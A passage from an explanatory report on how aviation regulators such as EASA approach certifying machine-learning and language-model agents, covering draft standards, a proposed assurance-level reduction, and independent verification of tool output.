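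The standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when the target for publication was June 2026 (SAE International, 2025). EUROCAE still lists the document as a draft, now due on December 31, 2026. A manufacturer that wants to certify a machine-learning system today has to agree on the details with the regulator case by case. This is slower and makes it harder for other companies and the public to judge what evidence was enough.

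### Whether the rules cover language-model agents

EASA's 2024 guidance does not cover large language models. It groups them with hybrid AI, which combines different techniques, and leaves both for later editions. EASA had not yet extended the guidance when the proposed rules came out in November 2025, so those rules are unlikely to give the developer of an agent built on a large language model a route to approval.

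In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge). According to mefby's personal essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft also covers language models and cautiously allows off-the-shelf ones, with strict limits on criticality. The essay also describes a change that could let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, with approval from a board at EASA. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures.

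The reduction has a reasonable basis, because a regulator that considers only the consequences of failure may keep out a system that would prevent more accidents than it causes. But the reduction would let a developer provide less evidence about failures because of a predicted benefit, which may be just as hard to establish. The board should ask for results from flights in which the system runs without controlling anything, so engineers can compare its choices with the pilots' actions.

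Even with these additions, a language-model agent fits badly with aviation's method, which starts with a defined function and a list of the ways it can fail. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can create new sequences of actions and that their errors can accumulate from one step to the next. An engineer can list what happens if MCAS moves the tail when it shouldn't, but not everything an agent might do with access to the same controls. The survey proposes graded certification for agents, modelled partly on aviation's, but that would work only if developers first restricted each agent to a set of actions small enough to classify.

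Aviation is more likely to use language models where a person or a conventional program can check the result. AVweb reports that the finalists in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference included a tool that analyses safety reports, another that helps engineers with certification paperwork, and a cockpit assistant that compares options for the crew. The assistant's maker said "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

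EASA suggests that a software tool used by an aviation organisation may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs approval in proportion to the risk. An engineer who checks an agent's maintenance summary against the original records is verifying its output, but if she signs off after reading only the summary, the airline needs evidence of how often the agent omits defects such as a cracked part.
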